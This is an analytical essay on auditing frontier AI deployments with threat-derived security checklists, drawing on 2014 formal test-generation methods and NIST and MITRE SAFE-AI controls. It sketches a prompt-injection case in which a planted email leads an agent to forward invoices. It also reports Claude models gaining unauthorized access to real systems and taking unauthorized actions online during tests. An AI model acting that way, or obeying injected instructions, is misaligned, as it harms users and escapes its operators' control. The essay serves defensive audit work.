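# Can security checklists built from threat lists be used to audit frontier AI deployments?

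## Threats, mechanisms and the parts of an AI deployment

A security checklist sets out the protections that an auditor expects to find in a computer system, with a test for each. Engineers often derive one from a threat list, which catalogues the ways that attack, abuse or failure could harm the system, its data or other people. In *A Formal Approach to Distributed System Security Test Generation*, Khlevnoy and Shchurov (2014) formalised this method for distributed systems, in which many computers work together over a network. They match each threat to the parts of the system it could affect and ask for at least one protection against it. Whether the same approach works for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, is disputed.

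### Who can read the weights?

An auditor might ask any frontier AI company who can read the model weights, and how an auditor would know. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model turns an input into an answer. Zougkalas (2026) explains in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* that a thief who has them gets much of the value of a very expensive development effort and can run the model without the developer's restrictions. RAND, an American research institute, writes that stolen weights would give an attacker "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

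The threat is that somebody copies the weights without permission. It could be a foreign intelligence service, a criminal group, an employee, or a technician at the cloud company whose data centre houses the machines. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers called for tighter limits on what employees can access after an alleged attempt to make secret recordings at OpenAI drew attention to insider threats in October 2026. The auditor needs to know who is able to read a file as well as who has permission to, because these can be different people.

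Companies usually respond to a threat first with a control, which is a written requirement in a standard for some protection or procedure. A control for the weights, for example, might require that nobody acting alone can copy them out of storage. The best-known American catalogue of controls is SP 800-53, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

A mechanism is a specific feature of the system that stops or detects the threat. Anthropic's report on the ASL-3 Standard, a set of safeguards for its more capable models, describes several that protect model weights. One, two-party authorization, requires a second person to approve a sensitive action. Another limits egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the network, which makes smuggling out a very large file slow and conspicuous.

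To test the first of these, someone could log in as an ordinary engineer, request the weights, try to approve the request from the same account, and record what happened. An audit is broader than a test. The auditor, preferably someone who did not build the system, compares it with the requirements and judges whether the evidence shows that it meets them.

Suppose a company's policy names twelve people who may read the weights, which is a control on paper. The storage system's permission list is a mechanism in place, but it may include automated accounts that nobody thought of when writing the policy, and a backup copy may have its own list. The auditor has a verified mechanism only after somebody has tried to read the weights in the running system from accounts that should not have access, and has recorded that the attempts failed. Even then, the result covers only the accounts and copies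 that the tester tried.

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a *Financial Times* story of 4 December 2026 in which two people familiar with security reviews put both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal groups but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to the method, but it casts less doubt on the rating, because Anthropic's own August risk report had already said that its safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers using previously unknown software flaws.

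Reviews that a company invites can also be limited to documents. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. They expected the terms to differ in future. Reviewers who see only documents can find weak arguments but cannot check whether the permission list in use matches the policy.

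Outsiders sometimes test the running system. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI as part of a bug-hunting programme, in which a company lets outsiders look for flaws and report them. The researchers were from Hacktron, a small Indian firm (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). A break-in like this provides strong evidence about the route the testers took but almost none about the routes they didn't try.

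A mechanism can also be in place, work well, and still miss a large part of the traffic. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 until April 2026, they did not run on the platforms where people talk to its models and rate the answers to produce training feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), citing Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), reports that roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so an auditor reading the log would have seen no sign of trouble.

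Anthropic later used another model to check everything the people had typed and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from its own teams or from red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers). Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. One harmless test message, written to trigger the classifier and sent through the feedback platform, would have exposed the fault much earlier. But in its February risk report, the company had not counted those platforms as a place where risk could arise, so a checklist drawn from that report would have omitted them.

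### The eight parts of a hosted model

So an auditor needs a description of the whole deployment before testing any of it. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, distinguishes a model, which is the trained network with its weights, from a system, which is something larger that the model is built into. A deployment is a system in this sense. It consists of the model and the accounts, interfaces, tools, data stores, weight storage and logs through which people run and use it. When a company hosts a model, it keeps the weights on machines it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. Companies divide their deployments differently, but eight parts are enough to follow a request from start to finish.

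- The account and key service registers users and issues API keys, the secret strings with which a program identifies itself. Somebody may steal a key, open accounts under false names, or keep access after leaving a job.
- The API gateway receives each request, checks the key, applies limits on volume and passes the request on. It may let through a request that it should refuse, or a flood of requests that look harmless one at a time. In September 2026 US agencies warned that six China-based firms had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok by large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports.
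- The input/output safety classifier screens what users send and what the model answers, and blocks certain harmful content. It may fail to recognise a harmful request, or, as on Anthropic's feedback platforms, it may not run on some of the traffic at all.
- The inference server loads the weights into memory and computes the answer. It may leak one user's data to another, or expose internal material that the company meant to keep hidden. The security firm Xint found a fault of roughly the latter kind in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations: it let researchers move reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model produces on its way to an answer, from one model to another. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, notes that this could make distillation cheaper.
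- The tool server connects the model to other programs, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a code interpreter. With tools the model can work as an agent, acting over several steps. A tool may have wider permissions than the user on whose behalf the agent acts, or an attacker may run the tool server and use it to steal data.
- The document store holds files that the model can look up while answering. It may return a file that the user has no right to see, or one that an attacker planted there.
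- The weight store keeps the weights and releases them to the inference servers. Somebody may copy them or tamper with them.
- The log pipeline records requests, flags and access to sensitive files, and sends the records to people or programs that review them. Records may be missing, or nobody may read them. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, published a letter asking Anthropic whether anyone had collected the network logs of certain test environments, and who was responsible for reviewing them.

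Some of these failures arise from how the parts connect. Every component on the feedback platforms may have worked as its builders intended, yet the traffic still reached the model without a working block. An auditor therefore has to examine each path a request can take as well as each component.

The same threat can also appear in more than one part of a deployment. Model weights are in the weight store and in the memory of every inference server that runs the model, so even perfect access control on the store would not stop someone from reading them from a server.

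### Access-control gaps, misuse and prompt injection

The list above mixes access-control gaps with misuse, and an auditor has to look for them in different ways. An access-control gap lets a person, program or agent reach or do something that policy does not allow. Misuse is harmful use of a model's abilities by someone who has access to it. Ordinary security has long made a similar distinction. IT-Grundschutz, the German catalogue that Khlevnoy and Shchurov used, has separate entries for unauthorized access to IT systems and abuse of authorizations.

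Anthropic had a clear access-control gap on the same feedback platforms in April 2026. The Next Web reports that a handful of contractors at outside data-labeling firms found a flaw that gave them an API key, which they used to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until Anthropic received an outside tip and contained the problem within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or customer data. The gap would have existed even if no contractor had found it, so a tester can look for such gaps before any harm occurs.

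An AI agent can itself take unauthorized actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had reached the internet because a third party had misconfigured the test environment. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, the testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorized actions online. Testing whether the model could get online would have caught the misconfiguration, but not the fault at the Institute, which lay in what the model could do with the access it was given.

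People can misuse an AI system without violating any of its permissions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm that include cyber operations, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. The operators ranged from suspected state-sponsored groups to sellers of commercial spyware. Some cases involved systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents, and another involved a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users. Thousands of honest customers also use valid, paid accounts to do the kind of work that goes into a dating app, such as writing its software.

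This difference affects how an auditor tests for each. They can check for an access-control gap against the policy, which specifies in advance whether an account may read a file. For misuse the auditor often has no such answer, because the same request can be harmless from one person and part of a crime from another. The mechanism that should catch misuse is also likely to be a classifier, which is right most of the time but not always. Companies separate the two in their safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the security of model weights, which keeps unauthorized people out, separately from the measures that apply to a model in use. Chu (2026) also separates them in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, which reviews 116 papers and leaves misuse by humans to a separate literature.

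One event can still involve both an access-control gap and misuse, as when a thief logs in with a stolen key and has the model write malware. Stolen weights are the extreme case, since the thief can run the model without a classifier or a log.

Prompt injection is harder to place. It occurs when a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward all recent invoices to a certain address. A human assistant would find this odd, but the model may follow the instruction and send the invoices.

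The stranger in this example has no account and has broken no password, and the user has done nothing wrong. The agent had permission to read and send the mail, so each check would pass on its own. The hidden text can also be in a web page or a stored document. Chu describes malicious tool servers that put it in a tool's description, which a model reads to determine what the tool does. The harm may also be delayed, because a planted document can alter an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later.

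### The dispute

People who want frontier AI deployments audited disagree about how much checklists can accomplish. Some think auditors should extend the control catalogues they already have. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes overlays, each a selection and adjustment of SP 800-53 controls for one kind of AI system, because many organisations already apply those controls and know how to assess them. Others favour checks outside the model, such as a permission check at the tool server that works regardless of what text the model produces. A third group thinks a deployment is too small a unit to audit, and that auditors should examine whole companies together with their safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The three groups disagree about whether any threat list, including published ones for AI such as MITRE ATLAS,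 is complete enough to build on, and whether a passed test shows that a mechanism works. They also disagree about whether a checklist can cover misuse by authorised users at all, and whether separate checks can cover actions that do harm only in combination, or a system that changes after the audit.

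## How the 2014 distributed-systems method turns threats into tests

Khlevnoy and Shchurov wanted to prevent three mistakes they saw behind many failed systems. Designers had protected the wrong things, protected the right things in the wrong way, or forgotten something altogether. They proposed writing a formal list of objectives while designing a system, then showing while building it that each objective has at least one protection mechanism. They admitted that working engineers see formal methods as "widely taught in universities and not used anywhere in the real world", but thought experience and intuition often fail when a system is complex or unusual.

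Distributed systems made this harder because both network engineers and software engineers looked after them. The two professions approached security differently, shared few models and even used different vocabularies. A single checklist therefore needed a threat list that covered both kinds of work and a system model in which each profession could find its own equipment.

### Forty-six threats and six layers

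The method takes its starting questions from ITU-T X.805, a 2003 International Telecommunication Union standard on the security of end-to-end communications. The questions are what kind of protection a system needs, against which threats, and for which activities and groups of equipment. The threats come from a threat list, and the activities and equipment come from a model of the system.

Khlevnoy and Shchurov preferred the threat list in IT-Grundschutz to the one in the 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 27005, the international standard on managing information-security risk. The two lists are compatible, but ISO arranges its typical threats as a tree, while IT-Grundschutz puts them in one flat sequence and describes each in detail. With a flat list, an engineer can check each threat against a system without first deciding how many levels of the tree to use. The method does not depend on IT-Grundschutz,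 and a company could use another list if the law or its own policy required it.

The list has 46 threats, from fire (T 0.01) to loss of integrity of sensitive information (T 0.46). Many have nothing to do with hackers, such as water, dust, power failure, bad planning and absent staff. Others are closer to what people usually mean by security, including eavesdropping, identity theft, malicious software and extortion.

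Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which publishes IT-Grundschutz, is replacing it with a successor called Grundschutz++. According to Oppelt's *Grundschutz++*, the office plans to start a pilot in April 2026, publish the methodology in October 2026, and stop certifying under the old scheme after October 2031. The old catalogue came as PDF files with one module each. According to heise online's *BSI publishes first guide for IT Basic Protection++*, the new one consists of three files in OSCAL, a machine-readable format for security controls, and the first guide to it is for pilot projects only. Reinhardt (2026), in *Know how2go IT Grundschutz zu Grundschutz*, describes 19 "practices", each a bundle of requirements for some process within an organisation. Software could read such a catalogue directly, which would help with generating checklists automatically, but the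 2014 method needs a list of threats, and a catalogue of requirements lists controls instead.

To represent the system, the method builds on an earlier model by one of its inventors. *A Formal Model of Distributed Systems For Test Generation Missions* (Shchurov, 2014) describes a system as four stacked graphs, with components as nodes and connections as the lines between them. The physical layer, at the bottom, holds the hardware. The logical layer above it holds virtual machines and virtual networks, and the system layer above that holds services and applications. The functional layer, at the top, shows the system as its users see it, for instance as a factory-control service and its subscribers. Vertical links between the layers record what runs on what, such as several virtual machines on one server.

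Some of the 46 threats did not fit any of the four layers. Climate damage and power failure concern the building, and social engineering targets people. Khlevnoy and Shchurov therefore added an engineering layer at the bottom, which covers power supply, climate control and physical security, and a social layer at the top, which covers people or groups and their working relationships.

On each layer *n*, the objects that need protection are

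Oₙ = Vₙ ∪ Tₙ

where Vₙ is the set of components and Tₙ is the set of data flows between components that have to communicate. The threats divide in the same way:

Thₙ = Thₙ₁ ∪ Thₙ₂

Thₙ₁ contains the threats that affect components, and Thₙ₂ contains those that affect data flows. Some threats are in both sets. Eavesdropping, for instance, affects both the devices on the physical layer and the traffic between them. A checklist item pairs one threat with one object it could affect, such as malicious software with a mail server.

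### 506 items for a very simple system

To count the items on a layer, Khlevnoy and Shchurov multiply the number of component threats by the number of components, do the same for flows, and add the two results. With vertical bars for "the number of", that gives

|Sₙ| = |Thₙ₁| |Vₙ| + |Thₙ₂| |Tₙ|

The 2014 paper applies this method to a system it describes as very simple. The system layer has 14 components and 15 data flows. Thirteen threats on that layer affect components and five affect data flows, so the layer needs 14 × 13 + 15 × 5 = 257 items. All six layers together need 506.

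| Layer | Components | Threats to components | Data flows | Threats to flows | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 4 | 13 | 3 | 2 | 58 |
| Functional | 2 | none | 1 | none | none |
| System | 14 | 13 | 15 | 5 | 257 |
| Logical | 6 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 58 |
| Physical | 7 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 53 |
| Engineering | 4 | 15 | 4 | 5 | 80 |
| Total | | | | | 506 |

The number of component items grows in proportion to the number of components. The number of flows can grow much faster, because each new component may have to communicate with every existing one. There are |V|(|V| − 1)/2 possible pairs among |V| components, so doubling the components from 14 to 28 roughly quadruples the pairs that may need a flow, from 91 to 378.

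Two components may also be connected by more than one route. Khlevnoy and Shchurov assume two independent routes per pair for commercial systems, which usually have some redundancy, and they leave out military, nuclear and aerospace systems. The maximum number of flow items is then |Thₙ₂| |Vₙ|(|Vₙ| − 1). For the system layer in the example, the maximum is 5 × 14 × 13 = 910 items, but they counted 75.

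Real systems stay below the worst case, growth with the square of the number of components, because most components don't connect directly to most of the others. Shchurov gives a larger example, an industrial control network whose system layer has 45 components and 132 of a possible 990 connections. If each connection counts as one flow and the same threats apply, that layer alone would need 45 × 13 + 132 × 5 = 1,245 items, more than half of them for flows. It has about three times as many components as the small system and almost nine times as many connections. The same network's logical layer has 34 components and only 33 connections, just enough to join them all.

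The checklist's 506 items show how many questions an engineer has to consider, but answering them could take much less or much more work than that count suggests. One mechanism can answer many items at once, as when a single login service guards all fourteen services. Other items need far more than one test. Pairing "abuse of authorizations" with a database, for example, could mean a separate test for every role that has access to it. Khlevnoy and Shchurov therefore inferred too much from the checklist's size when they thought it could easily explain the huge number of vulnerabilities in commercial systems.

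### From pairs to protections

The formal definition doesn't quite produce this count. Khlevnoy and Shchurov define the checklist as a mapping, Sₙ : Thₙ → Oₙ, which is how mathematicians write a function. A function would give each threat exactly one object of each kind. The system layer would then have 18 items instead of 257, and the whole system 70 instead of 506. In the accompanying text they require something looser, that each threat has at least one object. But the count pairs every component threat with every component on its layer, and every flow threat with every flow:

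Sₙ = (Thₙ₁ × Vₙ) ∪ (Thₙ₂ × Tₙ)

An auditor should prefer the version that pairs every threat with every object, because if one object per threat were enough, an engineer could check a single service for malicious software and ignore the other thirteen. However, some pairs make no sense for a particular component, so somebody has to remove them by hand and should record why.

The engineer also has to use judgement when assigning threats to layers, because Khlevnoy and Shchurov give no rule for it. They treat message replay, in which an attacker records a valid message and resends it, as a threat to services but not to the flows between them. They list manipulation of hardware and software only on the social layer, which consists of people, so no checklist item pairs it with a server. Both choices are defensible, since the receiving service has to reject a replayed message and a person does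 the manipulating. But another team could reasonably assign these threats differently and get a different checklist. For example, adding replay to the system layer's flow threats would create 15 more items.

The functional layer is the oddest case because it has two components and a flow but no threats, and so no checklist items, although the definitions rule out an empty checklist for any layer. When some threats did not fit the four-layer model, Khlevnoy and Shchurov concluded that the model was missing layers. They could likewise have concluded from the functional layer that the threat list was incomplete. One possible missing threat is harmful use of a service that works as intended, which would include much of the misuse of a hosted AI model.

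The security method also omits the vertical links, which Shchurov had included because a failure on one layer can disable much of what runs above it. Its protected objects are only components and flows, so no item covers the link between a virtual machine and the server beneath it. An auditor worried about an attack that crosses from one virtual machine to another through their shared server would have to look for it under some other item.

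A more serious omission is that the mathematics leaves out the requirement, stated in the introduction, that each objective meet at least one protection mechanism. The definitions include threats, objects and pairs of the two, but no mechanisms. To express the requirement, the method would need a set M of mechanisms and a condition that, for every pair of a threat and an object in S, some mechanism in M protects that object against that threat. Without this addition, a company could generate all 506 items for a system with no protections.

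Khlevnoy and Shchurov call each pair a test case, but the pairs are not specific enough for a tester to run. For example, "Denial of service, mail server" doesn't specify how much traffic to send, for how long, or how slow the server must become to fail the test. They also ran no tests on their example. The case study ends with the count of pairs, and has no data on defects found or false alarms and no comparison with a tester working from experience. It is good evidence that a systematic list is long, but it doesn't show whether working through the list makes a system safer.

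### Tests that run

Xu, Tu and colleagues (2012) had already gone further in *Automated Security Test Generation with Formal Threat Models*. They generated security tests as program code and ran them on two widely used products, Magento (software for online shops) and FileZilla Server (software for transferring files over the internet).

Xu and colleagues also began by matching threats to a system. They took the threats from STRIDE, which has six types: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying that one did something), disclosure of information, denial of service, and gaining higher privileges than one should have. They went through all six for the functions of each product, so they started from what the system does for its users, a part for which the 2014 method produces no items.

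The method then represents the attacks as Predicate/Transition nets, a type of process diagram. A net has places, which stand for conditions, and transitions, which stand for actions that become possible when certain conditions hold. Suppose the threat is that one customer reads another's files. One place might stand for "the attacker has an ordinary account", a transition for requesting a file from someone else's folder, and a final place for "the attacker has the file". The conditions can carry data, such as the account name. A program works through the net and lists every path that ends in a successful attack, and each path becomes a test.

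A path is only a series of labels, so the tester also writes a model-implementation mapping. This links each element of the net to a block of code that performs the action or checks the condition in the real product. The program joins the blocks in the order of the path. Somebody has to write each block, but many paths can reuse it. Xu and colleagues could generate and run the code for most of their tests automatically.

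The tests found several security risks in each product. Xu and colleagues also ran the tests on mutants, which are copies of the software with deliberately planted flaws, and the tests detected most of the flaws. This is much better evidence than a count of items, because the experimenters knew in advance that each flaw was there. However, all the planted flaws imitated common vulnerabilities in C++ and web programs, so the experiment doesn't show how well the tests would detect an unfamiliar kind of mistake.

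Threat trees are a simpler way to describe an attack. The attacker's goal is at the root, and the branches below it are the steps or alternatives that lead there. Marback and colleagues published methods for generating tests from such trees in 2009 and 2013. *An Advanced Approach for Choosing Security Patterns and Checking their Implementation* (Salva and Regainia, 2020) summarises both. In the 2009 version, the researchers converted a diagram of the system's data flows into trees and read off sequences of steps. Regular expressions, which are templates for strings of text, supplied the input values for each step. In the 2013 version, people still turned the resulting scenarios into working scripts by hand.

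A threat tree produces a test of whether an attack works. If the attack fails, the tester does not know whether the defence stopped it or the attacker used the wrong input. Attack-defence trees address this by attaching each defence to the attack step it should counter. In *Using Data Integration for Security Testing* (2017), Salva and Regainia used these trees to generate test cases that check whether the attack step succeeds and whether the tester can observe the effects the defence should have. For example, if an application should reject malformed input, the test checks for an error message or no response.

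The defences in these trees are security patterns, which are reusable designs for common protections. The attacks come from CAPEC, a public catalogue maintained by the American organisation MITRE. For each attack, a program builds a tree showing the steps, the techniques for each step and the patterns that could stop it. The developer picks the patterns that suit the application, and the program drafts the tests, most of which are incomplete. Salva and Regainia had filled in the test code for only 43 of the 209 attack steps in the knowledge base, and developers must write the rest.

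In the 2017 trial, 24 computer-science students wrote tests for two deliberately vulnerable websites. They had to show that two attacks worked and that two defences, called Input Guard and Output Guard, were missing. At first they had the CAPEC catalogue, worked examples of the attacks and a catalogue of patterns. Only one student wrote a correct test for the missing Input Guard, and none did for the Output Guard. With the trees and the draft tests, 14 succeeded for the Input Guard and 23 for the Output Guard, although the average time rose from 46 to 60 minutes. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because the students had already attempted the same task, but a rise from none to 23 is hard to attribute to practice alone. The result suggests that people who can reproduce an attack may need help to test a defence.

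In a 2020 study, Salva and Regainia tried the approach on software they had not written. Ten pairs of students each built a small web application, such as a blog or a to-do list, and had to validate all user input. Salva and Regainia recommended the Intercepting Validator pattern, which sends every request through a central check before the application acts on it. They then tried SQL injection, which inserts database commands into an input field, and cross-site scripting, which plants code that runs in other visitors' browsers. A scanning tool sent nearly 75,000 malicious requests. After the researchers discarded false alarms, 21 errors remained, in five of the ten applications.

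To check the defence separately, they recorded which parts of each program called which other parts during the attacks. They compared the recordings with rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. One of the rules has the form

□(request → ◇validate)

and means that whenever a request comes in, a call to the validator eventually follows. The pattern in its basic form has four such rules. No application satisfied all of them.

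So five applications withstood the attacks although nobody had built the recommended defence correctly. Most of the departures from the pattern were harmless. Students had often put the whole check into one piece of code where the pattern calls for several, and one application broke only the rule about reporting errors to the user. Another application checked every input, but only to see that it existed, and the scanner found 14 errors there. An auditor who confirmed only that every input was checked would have approved it.

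If a checklist names a mechanism for each item, the auditor needs to test both the mechanism and the attack it is meant to stop. Salva and Regainia point out that a failed attack does not prove the mechanism works, because the attack may have failed for some other reason. If the auditor tests only the mechanism, a system that is safe by other means may fail. When the two results conflict, someone has to read the code, as the researchers did. Their evidence comes from student work covering one pattern and two attacks, and they do not generalize from it.

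In the 2020 paper, a test passes when the attack step succeeds, so a pass is bad for the application's owner. In the 2017 paper, Salva and Regainia use "pass" sometimes in this sense and sometimes in the opposite one. An auditor who receives a table of passes should find out what they mean before counting them.

Marksteiner, Ramler and Sochor (2019), in *Integrating Threat Modeling and Automated Test Case Generation into Industrialized Software Security*, come closest to a working version of the 2014 idea. They draw a diagram of a system's components and data flows, then apply threat templates to it to get a list of threats specific to that system. The list determines which attacks a test generator may use. The generator sends commands one at a time and uses each response to choose the next command, so it can reach states deep inside the system before it tries an attack.

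Marksteiner and colleagues built a demonstrator that targeted a data hub for connected industrial devices, to confirm that the approach is technically feasible. They report no vulnerabilities. They selected the threats by hand, programmed each attack themselves, and left analyzing how many threats the tests cover to future work. Language models have since made test code much easier to write, but someone still has to decide which result would count as a failure.

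### Five conditions

A checklist made by crossing threats with a system can justify a conclusion about the whole system only if five conditions hold.

The system model has to be complete, because the method generates no checklist items for a component that nobody drew, and an auditor can tick every box without noticing the omission. Matching the list of threats against the list of components gives some protection. Khlevnoy and Shchurov found two missing layers this way, because some threats matched nothing in the model. A missing server is harder to spot, because each threat already matches other servers. The feedback platforms that Anthropic left out of its February risk report were a gap of this kind.

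The threat list must also be complete, at least for the kinds of harm the auditor wants to rule out. A published list reflects what its compilers knew when they wrote it. When CAPEC gains a new attack, Salva and Regainia have to repeat three of the six steps they used to build their knowledge base, and any application tested earlier has not been checked against the new attack.

Each item also needs a test whose result settles whether the mechanism works. Tests for SQL injection come fairly close, because a tester can see whether the database has executed an injected command. Even so, after one student application received 17,237 malicious requests without an error, Salva and Regainia could conclude only that it seemed to be protected. Other threats on the IT-Grundschutz list, such as bad planning, have no obvious test.

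The checklist covers only threats that act separately. Each item contains one threat and one object, so no item describes an attack that combines minor weaknesses in two components. Auditors could test the items two at a time, but 506 items make 127,765 pairs, and an attack may need three or more steps. Nets and trees handle combined attacks better because they describe sequences. However, they include only the sequences that follow from what somebody put into the model, and an attacker can find others.

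Finally, a test result applies only to the version of the system that the tester examined. Adding one service to the system layer of the 2014 example creates 13 new component items, plus five more for every data flow the service needs. The new service may also create a way to bypass a mechanism that passed an earlier test. Automated tests make such changes easier to handle, and Marksteiner and colleagues keep theirs in a form that they can rerun after a change. However, rerunning the old tests will not reveal that a new service needs its own tests, so somebody has to update the model first.

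## The case for extending existing control catalogues to AI

Much of what can go wrong in a hosted AI deployment can also go wrong at a bank. Of the deployment's eight parts, only the safety classifier and the inference server are specific to AI. The account service, gateway, tool server, document store, weight store and log pipeline have close equivalents in ordinary companies, where security teams have protected such systems for decades. Several incidents at AI companies also involved ordinary security failures: contractors obtained an API key they should not have had, a third party misconfigured a test environment, and a setting switched off logging. Existing catalogues have controls for all of these.

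### What an AI deployment shares with other systems

People who favour extending existing control catalogues argue that an AI deployment is an information system and that auditors should treat it as one. Weights are a file and an inference server is a program on a computer, so whoever controls the computer controls the model. NIST designed its general process for managing security risk to be technology neutral, so that an organisation can apply it to any information system without modification. If this argument is right, an auditor needs to add controls only for the ways an AI system differs from the systems the catalogue already covers.

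The structure of NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, fifth revision, 2020) makes it fairly easy to extend to AI. It covers human error, natural disasters and foreign intelligence services as well as ordinary attacks. Many of its controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. AC-3(2), for example, requires two people to approve certain commands, and an AI company could include "copying model weights" among them. NIST also sorts controls into baselines, which are starter sets for systems where a security failure would do low, moderate or high damage. An overlay can adapt a baseline to a new kind of system by adding controls, filling in blanks and explaining how each control applies.

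Extending an existing catalogue is also practical, because assessors already know it and organisations that use it already have staff who plan the controls, check them and follow up on failures. NIST decided to build on its existing controls after federal agencies and companies asked for practical guidance and it received feedback advising against starting from scratch. A separate catalogue for AI would need its own assessors and years of argument about what each requirement means. It would also divide the audit awkwardly, because an AI deployment usually shares logins, networks and buildings with the rest of the company.

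The approach can even cover incidents that have no attacker. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It concerns cases in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits, without instruction from the operator or an adversary. The agencies tie their advice to NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework. Some of the advice is standard incident handling, such as keeping evidence and notifying those affected, and some is more specific to agents, such as verifying containment before an agent resumes work. The agencies accept that agents' autonomy and hacking skill raise new problems, but they handle these as additions to established practice.

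### SAFE-AI

The most complete published attempt is MITRE's *SAFE-AI*. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) wrote it to help assessors of AI systems when NIST had not yet adapted its catalogue to AI. They had US federal agencies in mind, which generally have to follow NIST's process.

SAFE-AI takes its threats mainly from ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE compiles it from real attacks and from demonstrations by red teams and security researchers. It resembles ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which are an attacker's aims at different stages, such as gaining first access or stealing data. The version in SAFE-AI has 14 tactics. One of them, "Initial Access", includes phishing, which threatens any company, and prompt injection, which threatens only those that use language models.

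ATLAS describes what attackers do, whereas an assessor needs to know what the defenders should have in place. SAFE-AI connects the two in a table with 40 threats as its rows and four system elements as columns:

- The environment is the infrastructure, including networks, computing and storage.
- The AI platform is the operating system, the application and the AI software.
- The AI model is the program that turns inputs into outputs.
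- The AI data is the material used to train and tune the model.

The table pairs each threat with each element and lists the SP 800-53 controls that matter most for that pair. Two other columns explain the threat and describe the residual risk. About a third of the 160 pairs have no controls listed, which the method allows because Kressel and colleagues require only that each risk be addressed in at least one element.

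This supplies the protections that the 2014 method's definitions left out, but they are controls, so somebody still has to name the mechanism that meets each one. The four elements are also much coarser than a list of components. In a hosted deployment, an auditor would have to apply the "AI model" column to the weight store and again to every inference server.

In the table, for example, the "loss of models" row covers somebody destroying or corrupting a model, while theft comes under "model exposure".

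| System element | Controls for "loss of models" |
|---|---|
| Environment | Access enforcement, least privilege, least functionality, out-of-band channels |
| AI platform | Access enforcement, separation of duties, least privilege, event logging, access restrictions for change |
| AI model | The five platform controls, plus content of audit records, least functionality, fail in a known state, tainting |
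| AI data | Least privilege |

Most of these controls would suit any valuable file. Least privilege gives each account only the access it needs, and least functionality switches off features that nobody needs. Access restrictions for change limit who may alter the system. Tainting is less familiar. In SAFE-AI, it means marking a model so that its owner can tell whether someone has removed a copy. Kressel and colleagues consider write access especially important, since someone who can only read a model cannot corrupt it.

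An auditor could turn the row into tests without much trouble. For the weight store, they could log in as an engineer who should have read-only access, try to overwrite a spare copy of the weights, and check that the log records who tried and when.

The residual-risk column for this row lists two risks: insiders may get past access controls, and somebody could corrupt a model without anyone noticing. The first is slightly overstated, because the row includes separation of duties, which exists partly to restrain insiders. The second arises partly because the row omits SI-7, the SP 800-53 control for checking the integrity of software and information. SAFE-AI includes SI-7 elsewhere among its controls for AI models, with a question about which tools would detect an unauthorised change to a model. A company that compares a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights with a trusted record each time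 it loads them would notice most tampering. The row also omits backups, an obvious protection against loss, but they have their own row. An assessor therefore shouldn't read any row in isolation.

That matters even more for "model poisoning", in which an attacker alters a model so that it becomes unreliable or behaves badly. The explanation covers attacks through the code, the training objective, the model's parameters or the training data. It recommends restricting access to models and data, testing continually, and recording what normal data and performance look like. Yet the four columns contain a single control, SR-3, which deals with suppliers. An assessor who followed only that entry would ask where the company got its model but might never ask who inside the company can retrain it. The row for data poisoning lists more controls, including input validation and system monitoring. Even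 so, Kressel and colleagues warn that vigilant monitoring and testing may miss poisoning, because nobody knows all the ways to do it.

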